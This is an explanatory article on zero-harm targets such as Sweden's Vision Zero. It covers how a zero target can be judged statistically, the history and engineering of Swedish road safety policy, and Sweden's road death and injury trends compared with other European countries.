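# Vision Zero and zero-harm targets in road and workplace safety

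## What a zero target is and how it can be judged

A zero target is a goal of no deaths, no injuries or no defects. The people who set one usually expect some to keep happening for years. The best-known example is Vision Zero, the Swedish road safety policy of 1997, under which nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Norway and Denmark adopted versions of it around 2000, and many cities have followed. Companies in construction, mining and metals have similar goals for injuries at work, which they call "zero harm", "Target Zero" or "Mission Zero". The idea dates back at least to the 1960s, when American defence contractors ran Zero Defects programmes that urged workers to make no mistakes. Does a goal that hardly anyone expects to reach improve safety, or does it direct effort to the wrong things?

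Defenders of zero argue that any other target permits some harm, since a target of 200 road deaths, read literally, makes the first 200 acceptable. Critics reply that the money spent preventing the last few deaths would save more people elsewhere, and that people who are bound to miss a goal either give up on it or hide their failures. The two sides often argue about different things because "zero" has at least four meanings.

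### Four meanings of zero

A zero target is sometimes a moral statement. *This is Vision Zero*, from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), starts from the ethical position that no one should die or suffer lifelong injury on the roads. It compares the roads with working life, rail, shipping and aviation, where this view is already taken for granted. Someone can hold the view and still expect two hundred road deaths next year. Because the view is ethical, a count of deaths can't refute it, though an ethical argument could.

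Zero may also be a long-term goal that guides an authority's policy. The Swedish parliament's version has no deadline, but anyone can check its practical consequences. It covers deaths and serious injuries but not minor collisions, so a roundabout that reduces deaths counts as progress even if it causes more minor collisions. The workplace equivalent is the zero accident vision, a lasting commitment to prevention without numerical targets for particular years. Zwetsloot and Kines (2023) describe Vision Zero at work as the challenge of preventing all serious accidents and all work-related disease.

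A dated numerical target is firmer, because anyone can check it by counting when the date arrives. San Francisco committed in 2014 to having no traffic deaths by 2024, and a company may aim for zero injuries in the coming year. Unlike a target of five, an annual target of zero is missed at the first injury. If that injury happens in February, nothing anyone does in the remaining ten months can meet the target, so there is a strong temptation to leave the injury unrecorded.

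Zero can also be a slogan, printed on a banner at the site gate and addressed to workers. A slogan by itself does not change a site's barriers or machines. It also shifts responsibility towards the people who read it, though workers often have little say over equipment such as the scaffold they stand on. A board can adopt zero as a moral statement, which middle managers then turn into an annual target and site offices into a poster, without anyone having decided to make these changes.

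### Interim targets, costs and injury rates

A goal without a date does little to help plan next year's work, so governments add interim targets, which are dated, countable steps towards zero. The Swedish National Road Administration's *1997 road traffic safety report* gives an early example: no more than 400 deaths and 3,700 serious injuries in the year 2000. Deaths had just risen by 6% in a year and serious injuries by 3%, and the administration concluded that it needed more effective measures than those it had.

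A country can set such targets without a zero goal. Sweden has had quantified, time-bound road safety targets since the early 1970s, according to Belin's doctoral thesis on Vision Zero as public policy. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the zero goal from that of the interim targets. Interim targets also expire. In 2006 the government asked for new ones and for an independent assessment of the work so far, and the Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008) summarised a proposal for 2020.

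Vision Zero arose partly in opposition to cost-benefit analysis, which ranks measures by the money value of their benefits minus their costs. To compare preventing deaths with construction costs and travel time, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government or a population is willing to spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in figures effective from March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million. That would be the total if 100,000 people each paid $142 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, and it is not a price on the life of a known person.

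The figure is also uncertain. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has since grown with prices and real incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) calls for analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. A road barrier that cost $10 million for each death it prevented would have failed a cost-benefit test at $9.1 million but passed at $12.9 million. Defenders of the method care less about the exact figure than about what else the money could have done.

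Psychological research gives critics of zero targets some support. Zero-risk bias is the tendency to prefer eliminating one risk completely over a larger reduction in total risk. *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) tested for it in a postal survey of American legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and waste experts. Respondents ranked three plans for cleaning up two landfills that leak into groundwater, one causing eight cancers a year in a large city and the other four in a smaller city. Two plans left some contamination at both sites and prevented six cancers. In the version shown to half of the respondents, the third plan cleaned the smaller city's site completely but prevented only five cancers, so it should have come last. Of these respondents, 42% did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first.

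Economists and waste experts showed the bias least. Fewer than one in ten of the legislators returned the form, so the percentages apply only to those who replied, and Baron and colleagues call conclusions about bias from a postal questionnaire tentative. Still, the experiment shows how the word "completely" can lead people to support a plan that saves fewer lives.

The usual measure of workplace injuries is the recordable injury rate. OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, requires employers to record a work-related injury or illness if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid, or if a doctor diagnoses a significant condition. The rate is the number of these cases divided by the hours worked and multiplied by 200,000, the hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Each case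 counts equally, whether it is a cut that needs stitches or a fatal fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a rate of 2.3 for American private industry in 2025, and 2.0 for construction.

### What a count of zero can prove

As keyhole surgery spread rapidly in the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication absent from a series may still occur later. The same caution applies to a town without a road death or a building site without an injury, and simple arithmetic shows how much caution is needed.

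Suppose a town averages λ (lambda) deaths per period over the long run. We can divide the period into m equal slices, each so short that it has at most one death, with a chance of λ/m. If the slices are independent, the chance of no deaths in the whole period is (1 − λ/m)^m, which approaches e^(−λ) as m grows.

| Events expected in the period (λ) | Chance of seeing none, e^(−λ) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
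| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

Construction firms average 2.0 recordable cases a year per 100 full-time workers. At that rate, about one in seven firms with 100 workers will record no cases in a given year, without changing their methods. A firm with 20 workers can expect 0.4 cases a year and has a 67% chance of recording none. For a firm with 1,000 workers, that chance is about two in a billion. Most clean records will therefore come from small organisations, whatever their policy on zero.

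The formula can also be used to put an upper limit on a site's true yearly rate, r. If the site has gone n years without an event, the chance of that record was e^(−rn), because it could have expected rn events. This chance falls to 5% when rn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so r is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", n event-free years exclude rates above about 3/n a year with 95% confidence, so thirty such years exclude only rates above about one event in ten years.

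Hanley, a Canadian statistician, described the rule of three in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon. For separate trials such as operations, the rule is an approximation that works only with more than about 30 trials. After ten operations without a death, the rule gives an upper bound of 30% on the death rate, while the exact bound is 26%.

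A clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster is unlikely. A plant that explodes on average once in 50 years has a 55% chance of going 30 years without an explosion. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand years takes 3,000 clean years, or 100 similar plants running for 30 years each. The rule also assumes that the rate has stayed the same and that somebody records every event. If half of all injuries go unreported, the bound doubles, and 30 years without a recorded injury rule out only rates above one in five years, instead of one in ten.

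Usually, though, people know more than the length of the clean run. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when it is used in a further decision, and argues for being candid and using all the information available. For example, a town might have ten road deaths in twenty years and then none in the three years after it adopts a zero goal. The clean years alone rule out only rates above one death a year, which is twice the town's old average, so they don't help show whether the risk fell. The older record is more useful because it gives a rate to compare against, one death every two years. At that rate, three clean years had a 22% chance of happening anyway. If the new policy had halved the risk, the chance would have been 47%. The clean run therefore roughly doubles the odds that the policy halved the risk, compared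 with its having done nothing, which is some evidence for the policy but not strong evidence.

### Three tests for a zero target

Judging any zero target means asking whether harm fell, whether it fell more than it would have without the target, and how the target affected budgets, reporting and attention.

To tell whether harm has fallen, one needs to count something that happens often. In a country that expects 500 road deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about 22, the square root of 500, so a drop of 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Single firms and sites rarely record enough cases to judge a change this way. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data on the recordable injury rate (TRIR) and found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. It concluded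 that using the rate to compare companies, projects or teams is statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance.

It is harder to tell whether harm fell more than it would have anyway, because deaths were often falling before anyone aimed at zero. A zero policy adopted during such a decline would appear to work even if it did nothing. In Denmark, almost 1,300 people died on the roads in 1970 and 582 in 1995, while car traffic grew by more than 80%, according to the transport ministry's report *Hver ulykke er én for meget* ("Every accident is one too many", Trafikministeriet 1997). Deaths therefore fell by about 3% a year for 25 years, and by roughly three quarters per kilometre driven, before the Swedish parliament voted on Vision Zero.

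Road deaths can fall sharply without a zero target. Trafikverket puts Sweden's annual number of deaths at 762 in mid-1993 and 551 a year later, a fall of 28%, which is far too large to be chance. Traffic shrank by 3 to 4% in 1993 after petrol prices rose, but that looks too little to explain the fall. If parliament had adopted Vision Zero in the spring of 1993, its supporters could have cited this fall as evidence that it worked. Organisations also often adopt new safety goals after a bad year, and a more ordinary year tends to follow whatever they do. A fair comparison therefore needs data from several earlier years and from similar places that set no such goal.

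Even when harm really falls, the target may also have affected budgets and injury reporting. It matters where the money came from and whether it would have prevented more deaths or injuries there. Changes in reporting are hard to detect because an unrecorded injury looks the same in the statistics as a prevented one. Deaths are harder to hide than sprains, so if minor injuries drop steeply while deaths and hospital admissions stay level, underreporting is the first explanation to check.

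Attention is the hardest of the three to measure. Managers watch the numbers their bosses watch, and in workplaces these often include the recordable rate. Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between that rate and fatalities. Based on their data, a firm that halves its recordable rate by reducing cuts and sprains has no evidence that its workers are less likely to die.

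## How Sweden's Vision Zero works

On 26 January 1995 Ines Uusmann, the Swedish minister responsible for transport, visited the Swedish Road Administration and asked what the country's long-term target for road deaths should be. Claes Tingvall, an injury researcher who had recently become the agency's director of traffic safety, answered "Zero". In *Vision Zero*, a memoir in a 2023 handbook on the policy, Tingvall recalls that the room went quiet until the minister said she would like to hear more. That evening the agency's director general told him that a safety director who talked about zero would not stay long. But the director general soon resigned after a conflict with Uusmann, and his successor backed Tingvall.

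Tingvall writes that the policy did not come from a planned process and that the idea behind it was not well developed at first. He had given the same answer in 1989, mostly on instinct, when a consultant asked him how many deaths to aim for in designing child car seats. Later in 1995, on the morning of a talk at the annual road safety conference, he dropped his prepared subject and presented the new ideas as if they were agency policy. The regional directors in the audience had not heard them before and were angry.

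Tingvall warns that his account is not objective. But Matts-Åke Belin, who served with him on the government task force that worked out the policy, also stresses luck and timing in his chapter of the same handbook. Uusmann had already named road safety as one of her priorities. Road deaths had fallen by more than 40% between 1989 and 1996, partly because of a recession, which made zero easier to imagine.

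The ministry consulted more than 100 organisations, and most approved. Civil servants weakened the concrete proposals and postponed most of them to get the other ministries to agree. The Social Democratic government submitted Government Bill 1996/97:137 on 22 May 1997. The bill therefore mainly set a direction, which probably helped it pass. Parliament adopted it on 9 October 1997 by 271 votes to 15. The 15 votes against came from Green members, who supported the vision but also wanted specific sub-goals, for example on children in traffic.

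The adopted text sets the goal that "no-one shall be killed or seriously injured" in road accidents and requires the design and function of the road system to meet it. The text replaced a set of goals from 1982, the first of which was a steady fall in the total number of people killed and injured. Under that goal, a drop in sprains and bruises could offset a rise in deaths.

### From accidents to crash energy

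Road safety work had traditionally tried to prevent accidents, and most accidents involve a mistake by a road user. In *Public Road Safety Policy Change and Its Implementation*, Belin (2012) cites a British study in which road users' behaviour was the sole or a contributing factor in 94% of crashes, and an American study that put the share at 93%. One might conclude from figures like these that governments should train, persuade and punish drivers. The Road Administration's previous strategy, drawn up under a psychologist, had prioritised people's attitudes to risk.

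According to Trafikverket, the main problem under Vision Zero is that accidents lead to death or lifelong injury, not that they happen. This reasoning comes from William Haddon, an American road safety expert of the 1960s, who argued that people are injured when a crash exposes their bodies to more mechanical energy than they can withstand. Belin cites a Swedish study by Stigson and colleagues that took a similar approach and traced about 63% of road deaths mainly to deficiencies in roads and vehicles.

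The 94% and the 63% can both be right. When a tired driver drifts across the centre line and hits an oncoming car at 90 km/h, the driver's mistake explains the collision, but with a steel-rope barrier the car would have scraped along the rope instead of hitting the other car. Training may make such mistakes rarer, but nobody expects it to end them. Vision Zero therefore takes human error as given and focuses on how much energy reaches the body when an error happens.

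The energy of a moving vehicle depends on its mass, m, and its speed, v:

E = ½mv²

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 60 km/h carries four times the energy it does at 30 km/h. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, used this reasoning to set maximum travel speeds for different kinds of road. The speeds in the table are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from the formula. The last column gives the height from which a falling object would reach the same speed. The Road Administration also used this comparison when it commissioned an artist to draw traffic speeds as drops from a height.

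| What can happen on the road | Maximum speed | Energy compared with 30 km/h | Equivalent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h | 1 | 3.5 m |
| A car hits another car from the side | 50 km/h | 2.8 times | 10 m |
| Two cars meet head-on | 70 km/h | 5.4 times | 19 m |
| Neither a side impact nor a head-on crash is possible | 100 km/h or more | 11 times or more | 39 m or more |

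The limit is lower for side impacts than for head-on crashes because a door has much less room than a bonnet to crumple before the force reaches the person inside. All the speeds assume the best current vehicle design and that everyone wears a seat belt. They are guidelines, and Tingvall concedes that the underlying model was hard to validate against real crashes. Tingvall and Haworth point out that, above a certain speed, a car will probably never protect its occupants in a head-on collision with a lorry, however good its design.

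If cars travel at 90 km/h on a road with no barrier between the two directions, the road authority can follow the table by either lowering the limit to 70 or building a barrier and allowing 100. Tingvall and Haworth call this making mobility "a function of safety". It differs from the usual practice of weighing lives against travel time, which economists defend. Better cars can also raise the permissible speed. A car that brakes hard for one second before an impact loses about 35 km/h, so a crash that would have happened at 70 happens at 35, with a quarter of the energy.

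Vision Zero's ideas have also spread under the name "Safe System". After moving to Australia in 1998, Tingvall presented Vision Zero to the head of the state of Victoria's road authority, who hated the idea. The authority's safety staff then gave the approach this less provocative name. Both names now mean designing roads, vehicles and speeds so that ordinary human mistakes do not kill or maim.

### Barriers and roundabouts

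The measure most closely tied to Vision Zero is the 2+1 road. Sweden had more than 4,000 km of undivided roads 13 metres wide, built mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, where traffic was fast and many people died in head-on crashes. Tingvall's team proposed fitting three lanes into the same width, with a flexible wire-rope barrier between the two directions of traffic. The middle lane switches direction every one to three kilometres so that drivers going either way can still overtake.

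The trial road had almost no support at first. The team could not find a project leader inside the Road Administration, so it brought in a retired engineer. Only 0.3% of nearby residents were in favour. The road opened outside Gävle in June 1998. Within weeks, several cars had hit the barrier without anyone being injured, and one of the drivers sent the team a cake. A year later, by Tingvall's account, more than 80% of Swedes wanted more such roads.

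Tingvall says the 2+1 design has cut the risk of death on these roads by more than 80% and saved more than 1,000 lives since 1998, or about 40 a year. His figures call for some caution because he promoted the design. If authorities chose roads that had just had bad years, a return to normal could explain part of the fall, but hardly most of it. A large effect is also plausible because a barrier that holds makes a head-on crash nearly impossible.

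It is unclear whether Sweden would have built these roads without the zero goal. The Road Administration's draft plan for 1998–2007 contained no special investment in them, and Björn Rosengren, who became the responsible minister in 1998, thought the zero goal was utopian. In January and February 1999, two collisions killed 13 children. In April the government announced an 11-point programme that began with the 100 most dangerous national roads. Annual spending on such safety investment rose from an average of about 300 million kronor in 1996–1999 to 1,888 million in 2000–2005.

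Belin argues that without Vision Zero the response would almost certainly have been better training for minibus drivers and for driving on slippery roads. After the crashes, the Road Administration did suggest a new licence requirement for minibus drivers. This was more than a year after parliament had adopted the goal, so adoption alone had not changed the agency's habits. It took public anger, and pressure from a parliamentary committee and an insurance company, for the goal to lead to barriers.

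Roundabouts are the clearest example of what changes when the aim is to prevent deaths rather than accidents. Early in 1995, shortly before the minister's visit, Tingvall happened to hear a researcher compare roundabouts with conventional intersections. The risk of death for a car occupant was more than 90% lower at roundabouts, but crashes with only minor injuries were slightly less common at most. Counting all injuries alike would therefore have made roundabouts look like a modest improvement. A roundabout forces drivers to slow down, and those who collide usually do so at a shallow angle instead of side-on at full speed. Tingvall and Haworth note that a safe intersection may even have more accidents than a dangerous one.

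### Speed limits, cameras and equipment in cars

Swedish speed limits only partly follow the theory. According to Eveby and Håkansson (2024), in *Vision Zero*, a road must have a median barrier to have a limit above 80 km/h, unless it has little traffic. A road without a barrier can therefore have a limit of 80 km/h, at which a car carries about 30% more energy than at the 70 km/h that Tingvall and Haworth considered safe for head-on crashes. In towns, the principle is 30 km/h wherever cars can hit pedestrians or cyclists. Yet just over 11,000 km of urban streets still had a limit of 50 km/h, which the Swedish Transport Administration wanted to lower to 30 or 40. Tingvall complains that politicians still set limits with travel time in mind, and compares this to letting parliament decide how much weight a bridge can carry.

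Sweden's speed cameras reflect the same trust in road users. Belin compared them with those in Victoria, where the police try to catch a large share of speeding drivers so that everyone feels watched at all times. The Swedish authorities put cameras on dangerous stretches, tell drivers where they are, and regard each fine as an undesirable result. Eveby and Håkansson report that fewer than 5% of vehicles exceed the limit at the camera sites and that more than 70% of Swedes view the cameras positively. Neither figure measures lives saved, and the first applies only at the camera sites, where drivers have just passed a warning sign.

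The evidence is better on seat-belt reminders, the lights and chimes that alert an unbelted driver. In the mid-1990s most Swedes wore belts, but only about 40% of the car occupants who died wore one (Tingvall remembers the figure as below 30%). If 85% of people in ordinary traffic wore belts, the other 15% accounted for 60% of the deaths and were about eight times as likely to die as belted occupants. Part of that difference comes from the belt itself and part from how people who don't wear belts tend to drive.

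Information campaigns were unlikely to raise belt use much, because most people who didn't wear seat belts already approved of them. A 2006 study of 3,000 Swedish drivers by Krafft and colleagues found that 82.3% wore belts in cars without a seat-belt reminder, 93.0% in cars with a mild one and 98.9% in cars with a full one. A 2008 study by Lie and colleagues, cited by Eveby and Håkansson, found a smaller gap, with belt use of 85.8% without reminders and 97.5% with them. Cars with reminders were newer, and their drivers may already have been more careful, but the higher belt use with stronger reminders suggests that the reminders themselves account for much of the difference. Reminders spread quickly after Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme that Sweden helped to found, included them in its ratings.

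Alcohol interlocks, which prevent a vehicle from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, have spread mainly among professional drivers. In 2017 the Swedish bus operators' association reported that 97% of public transport buses had them. Drivers suspected of drink-driving can also apply to have one fitted instead of losing their licence. Neither fact shows much about the effect on deaths, since most drunk drivers who cause fatal crashes are in private cars. Tingvall counts drink-driving among the problems that Vision Zero has not solved. He thinks it is unrealistic to make every driver blow into a tube before every trip, and hopes for technology that recognises drunken driving from the way the car moves.

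### Who answers for a death

If designers can prevent most deaths, it seems natural to hold them responsible when they don't. The 1997 policy, as quoted by Tingvall and Haworth, makes the designers of the system always ultimately responsible for its safety. Road users are responsible for following its rules, but if they fail to do so through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. The designers therefore remain responsible for safety even when a driver has broken the law, though the driver is still liable for the offence.

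Tingvall describes a crash outside Stockholm that shows why this was hard to accept. A car, probably aquaplaning, hit the concrete foundation of a lamp post beside Sweden's busiest road, and five young people died. Under Vision Zero, the Road Administration should have removed such foundations. The regional director wanted to replace the damaged one with an identical one, because any other choice would look like an admission of guilt and distress the staff. After an argument with Tingvall, the agency gave up the plan to install an identical foundation.

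Turning the principle into law was harder still. Belin and Tillgren followed the attempt from 1997 to 2009 in *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts*. In 2000, an official inquiry found that the law hardly regulated designers' duty to prevent injuries on the roads, unlike the law on workplaces and other kinds of transport. It proposed a new act covering all designers, but the government did not introduce it. Three more inquiries, reporting between 2002 and 2008, found the same gap, and the later ones suggested starting with road authorities alone.

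A binding duty eventually came with the Road Safety Act of 2010, which resulted mainly from a 2008 European Union directive that Sweden had opposed. The act obliges the state road authority to work "systematically and continuously" to prevent serious injuries. The duty covers only the trans-European network, which makes up about 20% of Sweden's national roads but carries 62% of the traffic. A separate ordinance requires government agencies to choose cars that meet high safety standards.

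Belin and Tillgren give several reasons for this meagre result. The category of "system designer" was vague, because the government's definition covered almost everyone except the individual road user, including road authorities, vehicle makers, transport companies, driving schools, the police and health care. The inquiries narrowed it to road authorities, but then the costs would fall on a few well-organised bodies, while the benefits would be spread over millions of road users who had no organisation to press for the law. The Road Administration said the cost estimates were too vague to justify going beyond the European network, and the government did not want more regulation. International traffic law, in the Vienna Convention, also places nearly all responsibility on the driver.

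The government relied more on persuasion, through crash-test ratings, joint planning with other organisations and its own purchasing. From 2003 it also had a road traffic inspectorate, which criticised the Road Administration for lacking a safety culture. But the inspectorate was part of the agency it criticised, had no legal basis of its own, and closed in 2009. Tingvall once thought a few ethical guidelines would be enough, but now suggests a legal duty of care for everyone who provides roads, vehicles or transport services.

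### The goal in regional plans

County plans allocate much of the money for Swedish roads outside the main network, and Vision Zero has been less visible in them. *National Road Safety Policy in Sweden as Reflected in Plans* (Värnild, Johansson and Tillgren, 2020) examined ten of the 21 plans for 2014–2025, chosen because their counties had set aside safety money for both state and municipal roads. These counties probably cared more about safety than most, yet only five of the plans mentioned Vision Zero. The researchers also sorted the reasons given for road measures under the government's ten transport aims. Road safety made up about 14% of the reasons and accessibility 29%, and safety was almost never the only reason for a measure.

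Counting the reasons given in plans is a rough guide to what gets built. One plan proposed turning Route 19, in southern Sweden, into a 2+1 road with a limit of 100 km/h, and cited both poor traffic flow and low safety. Under Vision Zero the two aims should go together in this way, since the road's barrier permits the higher speed. It is more telling that only three of the ten plans gave the number of people killed in the county, and only one the number seriously injured, because planners need to know where people die to direct money there.

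Värnild and colleagues blame the way the government passed the goal on to the counties. It gave them a national interim target for 2020 without setting each county's share, along with nine other aims that had no numbers. The researchers recommend sub-targets that each organisation accepts. Progress towards such targets would be hard to judge in small counties, where the number of deaths can vary by chance from year to year. The plan for the island of Gotland included a local version of the 2020 target, an average of no more than 1.6 deaths a year. If deaths averaged exactly 1.6 a year, Gotland would still have no road deaths in about one year in five by chance alone.

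## Sweden's road deaths since 1997 compared with other countries

Sweden had 203 road deaths in 2025, the lowest number since the end of the Second World War, according to *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the road injury statistics from Trafikanalys, the government's transport analysis agency. The official count was 541 in 1997, when parliament adopted Vision Zero. Annual road deaths have fallen by 62% since then, while the population has grown by about a fifth.

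Swedish road deaths fell unevenly. They first rose, to about 590 in 2000, then dropped to 471 in 2007 and, much faster, to 266 in 2010. Progress has been slow since then. There were 324 deaths in 2018, 221 in 2019, 204 in 2020 (the first year of the pandemic), 210 in 2021, 227 in 2022, 229 in 2023 and 213 in 2024. The new record low is only one death below the 2020 figure, and a total of this size typically varies by about 14 through chance alone. Deaths have in effect been level since 2019, at a little over 200 a year.

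### Suicides and illness in the statistics

Part of the fall since 1997 comes from a change in what the statistics cover. From 1994 to 2002, the official count included suicides and people who died of illness in traffic, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025 Kvalitetsdeklaration* (2026). It has excluded deaths from illness since 2003 and suicides since 2010. The 1997 figure of 541 is therefore too high for a direct comparison with 2025.

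Suicide counts from later years suggest how much the 1997 figure should be lowered to match the new definition. Suicides on the roads have averaged 28 a year since 2010, according to Trafikanalys' *Måluppföljningens indikatorer och mått 2026* (2026). Transportstyrelsen, the agency that runs the national accident database, reports 143 for 2012–2016, about 10% of all road deaths. If 28 of the 1997 deaths were suicides, the comparable count for that year is 513 and the fall to 2025 is 60%. If the share was 10%, the count is 487 and the fall is 58%. Excluding deaths from illness would lower the 1997 figure a little more, but it is uncertain how the statisticians of the time screened for them. The new definition makes the improvement look a few percentage points larger than it was.

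Excluding suicides matters more for comparisons over short periods. The official count fell by 92, from 358 in 2009 to 266 in 2010, and the exclusion accounts for roughly 28 of that drop. The total also depends on how thoroughly investigators look for suicides. Forensic doctors classed 90 road deaths in 2012–2016 as suicides. A special analysis group accepted 89 of these and added 54, which took about ten more deaths a year out of the official count than the doctors' verdicts alone would have. *Accident or suicide?* (Andersson and Sokolowski, 2022) describes the group's method, which uses three criteria, a graded scale from accident to suicide and, since 2012, extended psychosocial investigations.

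Leaving suicides out is also a decision about what Vision Zero covers. A median barrier stops a driver who swerves towards a lorry on purpose as well as one who has fallen asleep. Sweden's interim target for rail traffic includes suicides, but its interim target for roads does not.

### Three missed or narrowly met targets, and the one for 2030

Sweden missed its early interim targets by wide margins. The Road Administration had aimed for no more than 400 deaths in 2000, and about 590 people died. The target for 2007 was no more than 270 deaths, half the 1996 number, and 471 people died. Halving deaths in eleven years may have looked realistic after they fell steeply in the early 1990s, partly because of the recession.

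The Swedish government's target for 2020 was at most 220 road deaths, half the average for 2006–2008. Sweden met it with 204 deaths, but that count excluded suicides, while the base years included them. Subtracting 28 suicides a year from the base lowers the target to about 206, which Sweden met by only two deaths. The pandemic probably helped. There were 221 deaths in 2019, and more than 220 again in both 2022 and 2023.

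Sweden's current target is at most 133 road deaths in 2030, half the 2017–2019 average of 266. Deaths were high in 2018, and without that year the average would have been 237 and the target about 118. The EU aims to halve deaths from their 2019 level, which for Sweden means no more than 110.

In its yearly review of the transport goals, *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026), the agency Trafikanalys concludes that little currently suggests Sweden will meet its target of 133 road deaths in 2030, because the three-year average has hardly moved for several years. Using a preliminary count of 208 for 2025, the agency calculated that deaths had fallen by 3.4% a year since the base period and would now have to fall by 8.6% a year to meet the target. The final count of 203 improves these figures slightly, to 3.8% and 8.1%. If deaths keep falling by 3.8% a year, about 167 people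 will die on Swedish roads in 2030.

Sweden is also behind on two measures meant to reduce road deaths. On state roads with limits of 90 to 120 km/h, 85% of traffic travels on stretches that separate the two directions, compared with the 96% required by the 2030 target, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024*. Only 54% of traffic on state roads keeps to the speed limit, against the 80% required. At a May 2026 meeting of the agencies and organisations that coordinate Vision Zero, Trafikverket's analysts said that the necessary pace is difficult to achieve in practice (minutes by Mörk, 2026, *GNS möte nr 2 2026*).

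Sweden's remaining road deaths often occur on roads where speed limits depart from Vision Zero's own theory. Almost three quarters of deaths in 2025 were outside built-up areas, and the most common speed limits at the scene were 70 and 80 km/h. Roads without a barrier can have a limit of 80 km/h. Few deaths occurred on the fastest roads, most of which have barriers.

### Serious injuries, especially among cyclists

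Vision Zero also covers serious injuries, for which Sweden's two main sources give conflicting figures. Police counted 1,529 severely injured people in 2025, down from 1,597 in 2024. The interim target is a 25% reduction by 2030, to 1,605 on this count, so Sweden would already have met it. Hospital reports suggest that about 5,000 people suffered injuries likely to cause a permanent impairment of at least 1% in 2025. That is about 5% more than in 2024, and the 2030 ceiling on this measure is 2,800.

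Sweden's police figures on severe injuries are less reliable than its hospital figures. In 2014, the last year for which Trafikanalys could compare the sources, the police recorded 2,395 severe injuries, while 8,101 people spent at least 24 hours in hospital after a road accident. The police total was 65% of the hospital total for car occupants but only 8% for cyclists, because the police rarely attend when someone falls off a bicycle. Since then the police have had trouble with their reporting software and have given traffic work lower priority. A country that judged its progress by police figures could meet its injury target because the police recorded a smaller share of injuries, even if roads were no safer.

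The hospital figures have a flaw that works in the opposite direction. Hospitals used to need a patient's consent to report an injury to the national database, but a 2021 law made reporting compulsory. *Ranking EU progress on road safety* (2026), a yearly comparison by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), lists 3,818 serious injuries in Sweden in 2015, 3,503 in 2019, 3,784 in 2021, 4,718 in 2022 and 5,080 in 2025. The law probably explains much of the 25% jump between 2021 and 2022, but the 8% rise from 2022 to 2025 is harder to attribute to it. Sweden's 33% increase since 2015 is the largest in ETSC's ranking, but it combines a real change with a change in reporting.

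More than half of the seriously injured are cyclists, including electric scooter riders, whom Trafikverket counts in the same group. Their injuries declined slightly until 2020 and have risen sharply since 2021. Trafikverket thinks the law contributed, but also notes that injuries on electric scooters grew throughout the period. Deaths among cyclists have not fallen in fifteen years, while deaths in cars have fallen steeply. About 80% of cyclists' accidents involve no one else.

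A strategy built around the energy of cars is poorly suited to preventing these injuries. A 30 km/h limit protects cyclists from drivers but does little for someone who skids on gravel or catches a wheel in a tram rail. The estimate of 5,000 also excludes about 2,700 pedestrians who were seriously injured in falls on streets and pavements in 2025. Sweden does not class such falls as road accidents and has a separate target for them. Including them would raise the number of serious injuries by more than half.

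### Seven death rates

The table shows road deaths per million inhabitants and when each country or the EU adopted a zero goal. The figures for 2019 and 2025 are based mainly on ETSC data, in which the Danish and Finnish counts for 2025 are provisional. The final British count of 1,538 deaths in 2025 comes from TRL (2026), a transport research organisation. The Dutch counts from 2010 onwards come from Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025*. The other figures for 2010, and all those for 1997, are approximate rates based on national death counts. The EU had only 15 members in 1997, so its row begins in 2010.

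| | Zero goal | 1997 | 2010 | 2019 | 2025 | Change 1997–2025 | Change 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1997 | 61 | 28 | 22 | 19 | −69% | −33% |
| Norway | about 2000 | 69 | 43 | 20 | 19 | −73% | −56% |
| Denmark | about 2000 | 93 | 46 | 34 | 23 | −76% | −51% |
| Finland | 2001 | 85 | 51 | 38 | 34 | −60% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 2018, for 2050 | 79 | 39 | 38 | 42 | −47% | +9% |
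| Great Britain | none | 64 | 30 | 27 | 23 | −64% | −25% |
| EU (27 members) | 2011, for 2050 | – | 67 | 51 | 43 | – | −35% |

Sweden and Norway have the fewest road deaths per million people in Europe, less than half the EU average. But Sweden's lead over the next-best countries is small. Denmark's 136 deaths could easily have been 12 higher or lower by chance, a difference of two per million people. The leading countries are also close together by distance driven, with ETSC's three-year averages at 2.2 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in Norway, 2.6 in Sweden, 2.8 in Denmark and 2.9 in Great Britain. Norway's figure is not fully comparable because its distance total excludes motorcycles.

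Comparisons over short periods depend heavily on the starting year. Between 2019 and 2025, road deaths fell by 8% in Sweden and 15% in the EU, so Sweden appears to lag. Measured from the 2017–2019 average instead, deaths fell by 24% in Sweden and 16% in the EU. Sweden's figure changes this much because it had unusually many deaths in 2018 and unusually few in 2019.

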